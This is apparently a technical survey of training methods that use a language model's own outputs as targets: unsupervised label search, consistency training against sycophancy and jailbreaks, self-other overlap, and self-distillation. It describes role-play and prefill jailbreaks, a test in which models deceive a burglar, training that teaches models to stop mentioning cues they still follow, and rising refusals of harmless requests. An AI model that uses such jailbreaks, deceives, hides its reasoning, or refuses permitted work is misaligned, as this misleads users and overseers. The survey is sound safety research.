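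Mutual predictability also has a trivial solution, which is to give every example the same label. Suppose there are 50 pairs of claims like "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". If all 100 labels are "true", the model might predict each from the rest with a probability of 0.99, and the logarithms add up to about −1. If the labels are correct, the probability might be only 0.9, for a total of about −10.5. With α at 50, the correct labels score −527, while the uniform labels score higher, at −150, even after a penalty of 100 for the 50 contradictions, each counted in both directions.

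So the penalty alone is too weak in this example. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that they had to repair contradictions during the search. When they removed the consistency requirement from a task that involved comparing chatbot answers, the search almost always ended with the same label for every example.

ICM was tested on judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and comparing answers (Alpaca). The CCS figures are for the best layer.

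| Task | CCS probe | Fine-tuning on ICM labels | Fine-tuning on external labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The external labels for Alpaca came from one crowd worker per example, so they contain errors themselves.

In this version of ICM, the labels stay fixed while the model trains. A second version, for larger datasets, trains the model on most of the data, has it relabel the rest, and trains it on the new labels before the next round. Wen and colleagues used this version to label 5,000 comparisons for a reward model, then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model gave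 these scores, so they don't directly measure what people would prefer.

ICM can find a concept only if the model already connects it with the task. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model did not already connect mentioning the sun with being a better poem.

### Why coherence helps, and when it fails

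In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model generates its own labels, the supervision comes from pretraining. They define coherence as the log probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers, and prove an accuracy guarantee that gets stronger as the model's probabilities get closer to the true ones. Their theory predicts that these methods will fail on subjects the model learned poorly in pretraining.

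ICM uses a slightly different score, mutual predictability, which can favour different answers. Suppose two questions each have three possible answers, A, B and C. The model gives a probability of 5% to A for both questions, 35% to B for both, and 20% to each of the three other combinations of B and C. It never combines A with another answer. Qiu and colleagues' measure favours B for both. Mutual predictability favours A for both, because each A makes the other certain, whereas each B gives the other a probability of only 64%. A set of unlikely beliefs that support one another, like the claims of a conspiracy theory, can therefore get a high score.

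In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) found direct evidence that coherence helps. They used ICM to label survey questions as people in a given country or political group would answer them, then put the labeled questions in the model's prompt without updating its weights. The model predicted the groups' answers about as well as it did with real survey labels. With equally accurate but less coherent labels, it did about eight percentage points worse.

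This result seems to contradict the pseudo-label example, in which scattered errors were the harmless kind. The difference is probably due to the number of examples. A classifier with 100 labels of each kind can average out scattered errors, but a model with a short list of examples has to infer what they have in common, and scattered errors obscure it. Coherent labels make the concept clearer, which helps only if the concept is the right one. Predictions of Nigerian and Russian opinions did not improve significantly over a prompt without examples, and predictions for Brazil got worse. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that pretraining data is sparse or unrepresentative for such groups.

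Simpler methods may do nearly as well as ICM. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the models' own first answers after removing contradictions. This almost matched training on true labels for GSM8K and Alpaca. They also suspect that information leaked into the TruthfulQA result, because its consistency check depends on which answers have the same true label.

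In one attempt to reproduce ICM with its published code, the accuracy of the labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A developer without true labels couldn't measure that fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop the search.

Their own methods also failed in some larger runs. When the model produced new labels between updates, accuracy sometimes collapsed to 50–55% within two passes through the data. Training on one fixed set of labels avoided the collapse, but on small datasets, the method that used the model's first answers did significantly worse with fixed labels than with new ones.

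### A stable distinction, but which one?

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of these methods on data with more than one obvious pattern. They trained probes and varied prompts but didn't update any model. They also replaced ICM with a less compute-intensive method that repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as examples.

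One dataset contains political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, every method except probes that combined many PCA directions sorted the statements more by leaning than by accuracy. In another test, which used pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points.

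Structure also doesn't show whether a question has a right answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, the methods' confidence was about as high on the opinions as on the mathematics.

Consistency, confidence and mutual predictability can therefore pick out a stable distinction in a model's activations or answers, but which distinction they pick out depends on what is most prominent in the model and the data. Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency tests to have the same weakness, because a language model can represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the truth.

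A few labels could in principle identify the right feature. If eight features fit equally well and each could have either sign, there are 16 candidates, and four labels could be enough if each ruled out half of those remaining. But a label rules out a candidate only on a question where the candidates disagree. Suppose one candidate follows the truth and another follows what most people believe. They differ only where most people are wrong, and human labels for those questions are likely to be wrong too. Canavan and colleagues added labels from an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, but this only partly solved the problem.

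## Can a model be trained to match its own activations on another prompt?

A language model may answer a question correctly when a user asks it plainly, but give a wrong answer when the user mentions preferring it, a failure known as sycophancy. A model may also refuse a harmful request but comply when the same request is part of a role-play. In both cases the model already behaves well on one version of the prompt, and consistency training uses that behaviour as the target for the other version. The developer decides in advance which prompt to trust, so there is no need to search for labels that agree with one another.

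### Activation consistency training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a version that works on activations, called activation consistency training (ACT). It uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contains only the question or request, and the wrapped prompt adds an irrelevant cue or a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past the model's refusals. The loss is

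average over layers and token positions of ‖h(wrapped prompt, current weights) − h(clean prompt, initial weights)‖²,

where h is the activation. The target comes from the weights the model had before training, so it is the model's own but doesn't move. The published formula also puts a stop-gradient on the target, which changes nothing here because the target doesn't depend on the current weights.

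In the earlier example, a harmful prompt with the activation (4, 5) scored 6.4, above the cut-off of 4.5. Suppose a role-play wrapper changes the activation to (2, 3), which scores 3.6, below the cut-off. The loss is then 2² + 2² = 8. If the target is fixed, training can bring the loss to zero only by moving the wrapped prompt's activation to (4, 5). If the target came from the current weights and gradients flowed through both sides, training could also reach zero by moving the unwrapped prompt's activation to (2, 3). The two activations would then match, but the model would treat both prompts as harmless.

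Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on wrapped questions and overwrote its activations with those from the clean versions, at every layer and position in the prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Overwriting a single layer gave 65%.

Training at every position, however, made the model's behaviour diverge. One likely reason is that the cue's tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so their targets are arbitrary. ACT therefore compares only the longest ending that the two prompts share. This restriction may explain why the trained Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy only 64% of the time, much less often than with overwriting. It also leaves little text to compare when a jailbreak adds text at the end of a prompt, although ACT still reduced such jailbreaks.

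### Matching the answer instead of the activations

The main alternative is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model answers the clean prompt, and the developer then fine-tunes it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. Irpan and colleagues compared BCT with ACT on five models. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided sycophancy, and the percentage of harmful ClearHarm requests it answered after they had added jailbreaks to them.

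| Model | Sycophancy avoided: original | ACT | BCT | Harmful requests answered: original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 64% | 62% | 54% | 17% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 82% | 80% | 71% | 14% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 73% | 74% | 89% | 72% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% | 76% | 56% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 87% | 89% | 68% | 52% | 3% |

ACT and BCT are about equally good against sycophancy, but BCT is much better against jailbreaks. BCT also makes the model refuse more. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 94% of harmless requests that look harmful before training, 88% after ACT and 76% after BCT. Irpan and colleagues say they were wrong to expect that ACT would either fail or do much better than BCT.

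The two losses also change a model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, training with BCT reduced its own loss but increased the distance between the clean and wrapped activations, so a model can give consistent answers without having consistent activations. Training with ACT barely reduced BCT's loss.

Irpan and colleagues argue that self-generated targets avoid two problems with stored training data. The stored answers may follow guidelines that the developer has since changed, or they may come from a weaker model and make the new one worse. Their sycophancy results strongly support the second point. Gemini 2.5 Flash initially scored 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. It scored 89% after BCT, but 66% after training on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

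The jailbreak results were mixed. After training on refusals from its immediate predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 88% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 73% after BCT, but it also answered more harmful ones. So stored data may do little harm if the model that generated it isn't too old.

A target from the model itself is also only as good as the model's behaviour on the clean prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) argues that consistency training can strengthen faults a model already has. To avoid this, Irpan and colleagues kept only the jailbreak pairs in which the model refused the clean request.

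### MLP states and attention patterns

Each layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind these language models, has attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) match these components instead of the residual stream. Their MLP version minimises one minus the cosine between the MLP's internal activations on the two prompts. Their attention version compares how each head distributes its attention over earlier tokens, using a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. Both versions train only a small set of added weights and switch them off to compute the target, so the target still comes from the original model.

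On the held-out test set, attention matching cut the influence of sycophantic cues to 2% of its original level and MLP matching cut it to 19%, averaged over five models. Both did much better than BCT on this set, although ACT did best on cues added to MMLU questions. MLP matching also stopped a model from adopting the identity of a historical figure after reading facts about that person. But it lowered the average alignment score on harmless figures such as Marie Curie from 90 to 60, whereas BCT stopped the adoption without this drop.

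Activation matching gave no useful training signal against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Yes, absolutely". A language model computes each activation from the current and earlier tokens only. The prompt comes before the attacker's words, so the prompt's activations and attention patterns are the same with or without them. The loss is therefore zero from the start, even though the attack works. The table shows how much the attack increased compliance with harmful requests, in percentage points.

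| Model | Original | ACT | Attention matching | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 50 | 46 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 80 | 36 | 0 |

A loss that is already zero can't explain why ACT made Gemma 3 27B so much more vulnerable. Gautam and colleagues attribute BCT's success to where its loss applies. At each position in the attacker's words, this loss compares the model's prediction with what the original model would predict right after the prompt.

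Activation matching also backfired when a user kept rejecting the model's answers. Gautam and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B attempt a task for 20 turns, and each time the user replied that the answer was wrong, without saying why. Another model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high distress. In some runs, the prompt also gave Gemma a command it could use to delete itself.

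| Measure | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | BCT | ACT | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High distress at turn 20, everyday requests | 62% | 78% | 0% | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| High distress at turn 20, puzzles | 89% | 47% | 0% | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| Average frustration, puzzles | 4.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Self-deletion, everyday requests | 42% | 18% | 2% | 45% | 37% | 32% |

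Ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions also raised distress on everyday requests, so activation matching may not have caused the whole increase there. The evidence from the puzzles is clearer, because ordinary fine-tuning lowered average frustration and all three kinds of activation matching raised it. Self-deletion, however, mostly fell a little.

Gautam and colleagues think activation matching fails here because the clean prompt is just the original question. The wrapped prompt also contains the model's last answer and the user's rejection, which have no counterpart in the clean one. Many sets of activations could then satisfy the loss without making the model calm. BCT's target is a calm answer, which specifies the desired behaviour directly. However, Gemini rewrote some of those answers to fit the tone of the conversation, so they weren't purely the model's own.

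Their main text reports that BCT against frustration raised the success rate of ClearHarm jailbreak attacks from 0.49 to 0.87, but an appendix gives the same two numbers as the share of requests refused. One of these descriptions must be wrong, so it is unclear whether the training made the model more or less vulnerable to these attacks.

### When the target moves

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the student write its own answer to the wrapped prompt at every step. A teacher that receives the clean prompt then scores each token of that answer. The per-token loss is

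log p(token | wrapped prompt, student) − log p(token | clean prompt, teacher).

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the difference in log probability is 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, so only the text it scores changes.

Averaged over three models, on-policy training reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. Han and colleagues also trained an attacker against each finished model. The attacker succeeded on 12% and 4% of held-out requests for two Qwen3 models trained with BCT, and on 0% and 1% after on-policy training. BCT against jailbreaks also reduced the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to below 10% on three general tests, while on-policy training preserved much more of it.

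Rate matching has a target that does move. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, designed it because BCT can teach a model to stop mentioning a cue while still following it. The clean answer never mentions the cue, so BCT penalises any mention of it. Rate matching instead samples 128 answers to each version of a question and compares only how often the model picks the cued option. The reward for an answer to the wrapped prompt is

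−(p − p_clean) × (T − p),

where p and p_clean are the rates with and without the cue, and T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 otherwise. If the model picks the cued option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, an answer that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer gets +0.14.

The software measures p_clean again on the current model at every step. If p_clean rose to 40%, every reward would be zero and the model would be consistently wrong. Answers to the clean prompt earn no reward, so training doesn't change p_clean directly, but it could still drift because both prompts use the same weights. Imran and colleagues describe an optional extra reward that holds p_clean at its initial value. They didn't use this reward because the cued option is a randomly chosen wrong answer and nothing in the clean prompt favours it.

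On cues not used in training, rate matching reduced cue-following as much as BCT did in Llama 3.1 8B and more in gpt-oss-20b. When a cue changed the answer, BCT made both models much less likely to mention it. Rate matching mostly didn't have this effect, though it made gpt-oss-20b mention the trained cue less often.

In *Self-CTRL* (2026), the model states a rule about its own behaviour, and training rewards agreement between the rule and what the model does. By design, training can change either the rule or the behaviour. If the rule is to refuse certain requests but the model answers them, training can make the model refuse or make it state a looser rule, and both count equally as success.

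### Cues that happen to be right

These methods share a weakness that their original tests couldn't detect, because those tests used only cues pointing to wrong answers. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching on the same questions, then tested the models with correct cues as well as incorrect ones.

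Training reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones. On questions that the models got wrong without help, the original models followed each kind of cue more than half the time. The drop in this rate after training was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger for correct cues than for wrong ones.

This follows from the target, which records what the model would have answered without the cue, whether or not that answer is right. In all four methods, a model that ignores the cue completely has the lowest possible loss. Gupta and colleagues included 239 correct cues among the 1,213 training questions. On 144 of those, Gemma's answer without the cue disagreed with the cue, so BCT trained the model to reject correct advice.

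Replacing the target didn't solve the problem. One variant of BCT used the true labels to correct the target whenever the cue was right, and dropped questions where both the cue and the model were wrong. Gemma's tendency to follow correct cues still fell 1.06 times as much as its tendency to follow wrong ones, compared with 1.26 times for standard BCT. Gupta and colleagues had set 0.5 as the upper limit on this ratio for calling a method selective. Perfect selectivity may be impossible, because a model that can't answer a question may have little basis for judging a cue about it.

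The effect of training also depended on where the cue appeared. All the training cues came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching reduced how often models followed wrong cues by less than a tenth. Rate matching in Llama depended much less on position. Training BCT with cues in four positions made it work for cues at the end too, but halved its effect in Llama when the cue came first.

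Gautam and colleagues found that BCT changes activations in a different direction from the activation-level methods, but later results from Gupta and colleagues showed a similarity between the methods. Gupta and colleagues identified a small set of attention heads that carry cues to the answer, and reset those heads to their values on the clean prompt. This corrected 60–91% of the errors that cues still caused after training with any of the methods, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Consistency training therefore weakened the effect of cues without removing the mechanism behind it.

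### Self-other overlap

An earlier method matches activations on two prompts without treating either set as the correct one. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) took the idea from research linking empathy to similar brain activity when people think about themselves and about others. They reasoned that a model that represents itself and others similarly would be less likely to deceive others.

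The training prompts come in pairs that differ only in who is involved. One prompt gives "you" the goal of stealing an item and starts a sentence in which you suggest a room to yourself, while the other does the same for a character called Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference between the outputs of one attention layer on the two prompts. The test prompt gives the model the goal of stealing an expensive object, and Bob, a burglar, asks which room that object is in. Naming the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

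| Deceptive answers | Original | Asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, main test | 74% | 73% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 27B, main test | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| CalmeRys 78B, main test | 100% | 100% | 3% |

In a differently worded treasure hunt, the two larger models' deception rates also fell, from about 100% to zero, but Mistral's stayed at almost 100%. The starting rate also depends on the set-up. For Mistral, a workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%, while the later version reports a fall from 73.6% to 17.3%.

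Carauleanu and colleagues describe two passes through the current model and mention no stop-gradient, so gradients appear to flow through both passes. If the layer outputs (3, 4) for "you" and (3, 1) for Bob, the squared distance is 9. Training could move Bob's output to (3, 4), as intended. It could also move the output for "you" to (3, 1), or set the second number to zero for every prompt. Halving all the layer's outputs would reduce the squared distance to 2.25, but the difference between the two outputs would be just as large relative to their size.

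A stop-gradient on the "you" side would determine where the two outputs meet, but it wouldn't preserve the distinction between them, because the loss is designed to remove it. If the layer stopped passing on who wants what, the loss would fall on all the training pairs, but unrelated tasks would be affected too, because the same weights process every prompt. The loss for the language models has no term to prevent this.

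The controls suggest that it didn't happen on a large scale. In one test, the model and Bob have each seen the same object in a different place, and the model must say where Bob thinks it is. Mistral and Gemma still got every case right after training, and CalmeRys got 95%. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation marked out of 10, changed little for Mistral and fell by 0.4 to 0.5 for the other two. The distance between the two sets of activations also stayed well above zero. Across all MLP layers, it fell by 27% in Mistral and 47% in CalmeRys. In Gemma, it didn't change across the MLP layers but fell by 30% across the attention layers.

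These controls don't show why the models stopped deceiving Bob. An honest model would name the room with the expensive object, but so would a model that treats Bob's request as its own. The test about Bob's beliefs rules out that the models completely confuse themselves with Bob, but it doesn't test whether they still separate their own goals from his.

Carauleanu and colleagues added a safeguard in a second experiment, in which a simulated agent had learned to lure another toward a fake landmark. An extra loss term penalised the agent for moving differently from a frozen copy of the original agent given the same observation. Even with this term, training brought the agent's behaviour closer to that of an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. The researchers expected larger experiments on language models to need a similar term.

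## How does a language model teach itself by seeing more context?

Consistency training computes its targets from the prompt that contains less, while another family of methods computes them from the prompt that contains more. The developer adds something useful to the prompt, such as a worked solution, and trains the model to make the same predictions without it. Researchers call the addition privileged context because only the teacher, the model that produces the targets, receives it.

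In context distillation, an older form of this idea, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on the finished text. In three papers from January 2026, the student writes and the teacher only scores the student's text. The methods differ in the extra context the teacher receives. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which gives the teacher a reference solution. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes SDPO, which gives the teacher feedback on the student's attempt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which gives the teacher an expert's demonstration.

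### How the student learns from its own answer

One step of OPSD goes as follows:

1. The student receives a mathematics problem and writes an answer of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The software gives the teacher the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, followed by the student's answer.
3. The teacher writes nothing. In a single pass, it computes a probability distribution over the next token at every position in the student's answer.
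4. The software compares the two distributions at each position and updates the student to bring them closer, with a stop-gradient on the teacher.

For an answer of N tokens, the loss is

The training loss is KL(teacher ‖ student), averaged over N token positions, where the two arguments are the teacher's and student's distributions over the next token. Both distributions are conditioned on the problem and the preceding tokens, and the teacher's is also conditioned on the solution.

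Both distributions continue the same text, so they differ only because of the solution and any difference in weights. OPSD's teacher is frozen, while the other two methods usually use a moving-average teacher.

SDPO suits tasks such as programming, where running the code produces an error message. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The same model then acted as the teacher, with the feedback "Don't include n" in its prompt, and lowered the probabilities of only a few tokens in that answer, around the mistake. By contrast, ordinary reinforcement learning gives every token in an answer the same credit. If a task returns only pass or fail, SDPO gives the teacher a successful attempt at the same problem.

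SDFT depends on the teacher making good use of its context. Shenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B chose the right software tool for 42% of requests on its own and for all of them when shown a demonstration. Smaller models make weaker teachers. On science questions, SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven with 14 billion. Training the student on answers written by the same teacher worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, but not as well as SDFT, in which the student writes the answers itself.

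### The update for one token

Suppose there are three possible next tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student gives them (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). OPSD uses the forward KL divergence, which has the teacher's distribution first:

0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.184 nats,

where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. The reverse KL divergence swaps the two distributions and comes to 0.192 nats.

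The student computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. The gradient of the forward KL with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, or (−0.3, +0.2, +0.1), so training raises the first logit and lowers the other two. The reverse KL has almost the same gradient here. The two KLs differ much more when either distribution gives a token almost no probability, as in these cases with two tokens.

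| Teacher | Student | Gradient on second logit, forward KL | Gradient on second logit, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99, 0.01) | −0.49 | −0.05 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.49 | +1.15 |

In the first row, the student gives little probability to an alternative that the teacher gives substantial probability, and the forward KL raises the student's probability about ten times as strongly as the reverse KL does. In the second row, the student gives substantial probability to an alternative that the teacher gives little, and the reverse KL lowers the student's probability more than twice as strongly as the forward KL does. Because of these gradients, a student trained with the forward KL covers more of the teacher's options. With Qwen3-1.7B, Zhao and colleagues scored 43.9% on a mathematics contest after 50 steps with the forward KL and 37.5% with the reverse. Shenfeld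 and colleagues derived SDFT from the reverse KL but also got better results with the forward KL.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, prove that the reverse KL gradient at a fixed position equals a reinforcement-learning update. Each token's credit is the KL divergence minus the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. For the three tokens above, the credits are +0.75, −0.50 and −0.50. These credits depend on agreement with the teacher, not on whether the answer is right, so training can reinforce plausible tokens in a wrong answer. To counter this, the method adds a reward for correct answers and trains toward the teacher only on attempts whose reward is above the average for their problem.

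OPSD also caps how much each possible token can add to the loss, because stylistic words such as reasoning connectives would otherwise dominate it. Zhao and colleagues found that this cap prevented a collapse in accuracy. But at a single token, the published formula can move the student away from the teacher. In the example, the three terms of the forward KL are 0.39, −0.14 and −0.07. With any cap below 0.39, the first term becomes a constant and drops out of the gradient. The gradient is then (+0.12, −0.08, −0.04), so training lowers the logit of the token that the teacher prefers.

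### Reported gains

The main comparison for OPSD is GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that score above the group's average. The table gives accuracy either on AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, or averaged over AIME 2025 and two similar contests.

| Model | Test | Before | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, best checkpoint | OPSD, step 100 |
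|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 38.3% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Three contests | 37.1% | 37.7% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Three contests | 61.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Three contests | 61.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 63.4% |

Only the smallest model shows a large gain. The 4-billion-parameter model had hardly improved by step 100. OPSD needs far less generated text than GRPO, with one answer of 1,024 tokens per problem instead of eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. But Robert and Qader cite an equal-budget comparison in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2.

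Robert and Qader also warn against trusting small differences on such tests. AIME has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and OPSD's best gain of 7.2 points is about two questions. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds can differ by as much as 15 points. Zhao and colleagues averaged 12 answers per question, which reduces this noise, but the test still has only 30 questions. Some contest problems were also in the models' pretraining data, and Qwen models can improve even when the training signal is random. Robert and Qader therefore recommend adding a control in which the teacher receives random or empty context, and repeating the experiment on models from another family.

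In a later comparison, Liu, Fang and colleagues (*E2-OPSD*, 2026) found almost no gain from OPSD. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with their own implementation, and the model's average score on four contests went from 44.5% to 44.6%. They used different problems from Zhao and colleagues and had the student write long reasoning during training, which Zhao and colleagues had switched off.

The evidence for the other two methods comes from a wider range of tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The model answered 89% of test questions fully correctly after SDFT, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, the figures were 98% and 80%.

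### Losses on thinking models

Thinking models write long reasoning before they answer, checking their steps and correcting mistakes. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five of them with full solutions as the privileged context. Average accuracy on three contests fell for all five, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. Qwen3-1.7B had the largest drop, from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%.

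They then varied the teacher for that model.

| Teacher | Receives the solution | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% |
| The original model itself | Yes | 30.8% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the teacher saw the solution, so the solution caused that drop. The length of the training answers can't be the only cause, because all of these runs stopped the student after 4,096 tokens, while the tests allowed 38,912, and the run without the solution still improved. In another pair of runs, Qwen3-4B fell from 59.1% to 53.2% when it wrote long reasoning during training, but only to 59.0% when it skipped the reasoning.

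The damage appeared mainly when the tests allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as the originals or better, because they reached an answer sooner. With a limit of 32,000 or more, the originals did as well or better. A teacher that received only the final answer did less damage than one that received the full solution.

Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause in the scores of individual tokens. In one answer that ended correctly, the student had written "but" to question its own work. The teacher, which had the solution, gave that word a log probability 12.7 lower than the student did, making it about 330,000 times less likely. The teacher also gave lower probabilities to "wait" and "maybe" in similar places. After training, the rate of words for checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, and the rate of words for backtracking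 fell from 6.45 to 6.29.

The second change is only 2.5%, so a shortage of such words probably isn't the whole explanation. Kaur and colleagues think the words are a sign of a broader change in which the model explores fewer ways to continue, but say they haven't proved that this change causes the loss. According to them, recent versions of OPSD leave words of deliberation out of the training loss for stability.

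### Shortcuts that need the answer

A good teacher can make a student worse. Suppose half the problems have the answer A and half have B, and at some point in its reasoning the student can't yet tell which is correct. It can guess and be right half the time, or write "wait", work the problem out, and be right 90% of the time. The teacher has already seen the answer and has little need to write "wait", so training the student to match it can make the student guess more often.

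| | A | B | "Wait" | Accuracy | Average forward KL from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, when the answer is A | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 94% | – |
| Teacher, when the answer is B | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 94% | – |
| Student before training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 74% | 0.98 |
| Student after training | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 54% | 0.43 |

The student has to use the same probabilities for both kinds of problem, and the loss is lowest at the average of the two teachers. At that average, the student rarely chooses "wait", like both teachers, but lacks the knowledge that made waiting unnecessary for them. The loss more than halves while accuracy falls by 20 points. Reverse KL does slightly better, with a probability of 0.20 for "wait" and an accuracy of 58%. Kaur and colleagues saw the same pattern in their models, where the teachers stayed accurate with short answers, while the students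 learned to write shorter answers but did not match that accuracy.

*dOPSD* (2026) cites a more general result by Zhu and colleagues. If the context differs from problem to problem and isn't available at test time, the student can learn only a weak consensus of the teachers that see it. This suggests that the method should work when the context is the same in training and in use, as the facts about natural disasters are. Teachers given those facts agree, and a student can store the facts in its weights. Robert and Qader propose a similar rule, that privileged context helps only if the student can reconstruct it at test time.

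Changing the teacher's context can reduce the problem. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which the teacher received a critique that kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. This scored 5.27 points higher than giving the teacher the reference solution, which had changed its predictions even at tokens that were already right.

Another approach uses several teachers. In *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared seven, each given a different part of the solution, by letting them take over briefly at various points in a student's answer. The teacher that helped most at one point also helped most at another only about half the time. The researchers conclude that the best context varies from token to token, but each teacher's score at a point came from just four completed answers, so some of the variation is probably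 chance.

A student can also copy references to context that it never receives. Shenfeld and colleagues found that students sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although their prompts contained no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed these phrases.

### Narrower answers and collapse

Average accuracy can rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Researchers check for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Robert and Qader report a study by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. The teacher's context was a correct answer sampled from the student, and this answer usually followed the student's most common strategy. Training made that strategy even more common, and rarer strategies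 that also worked began to disappear. Self-distillation doesn't always reduce diversity, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT improved pass@k for every k up to 128.

Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across possible next tokens, doesn't reveal this narrowing. The model in Nicolicioiu and colleagues' study had higher entropy than one trained with GRPO, yet its solutions were less varied. A model can spread its probability over many ways to word a step and still use the same method every time.

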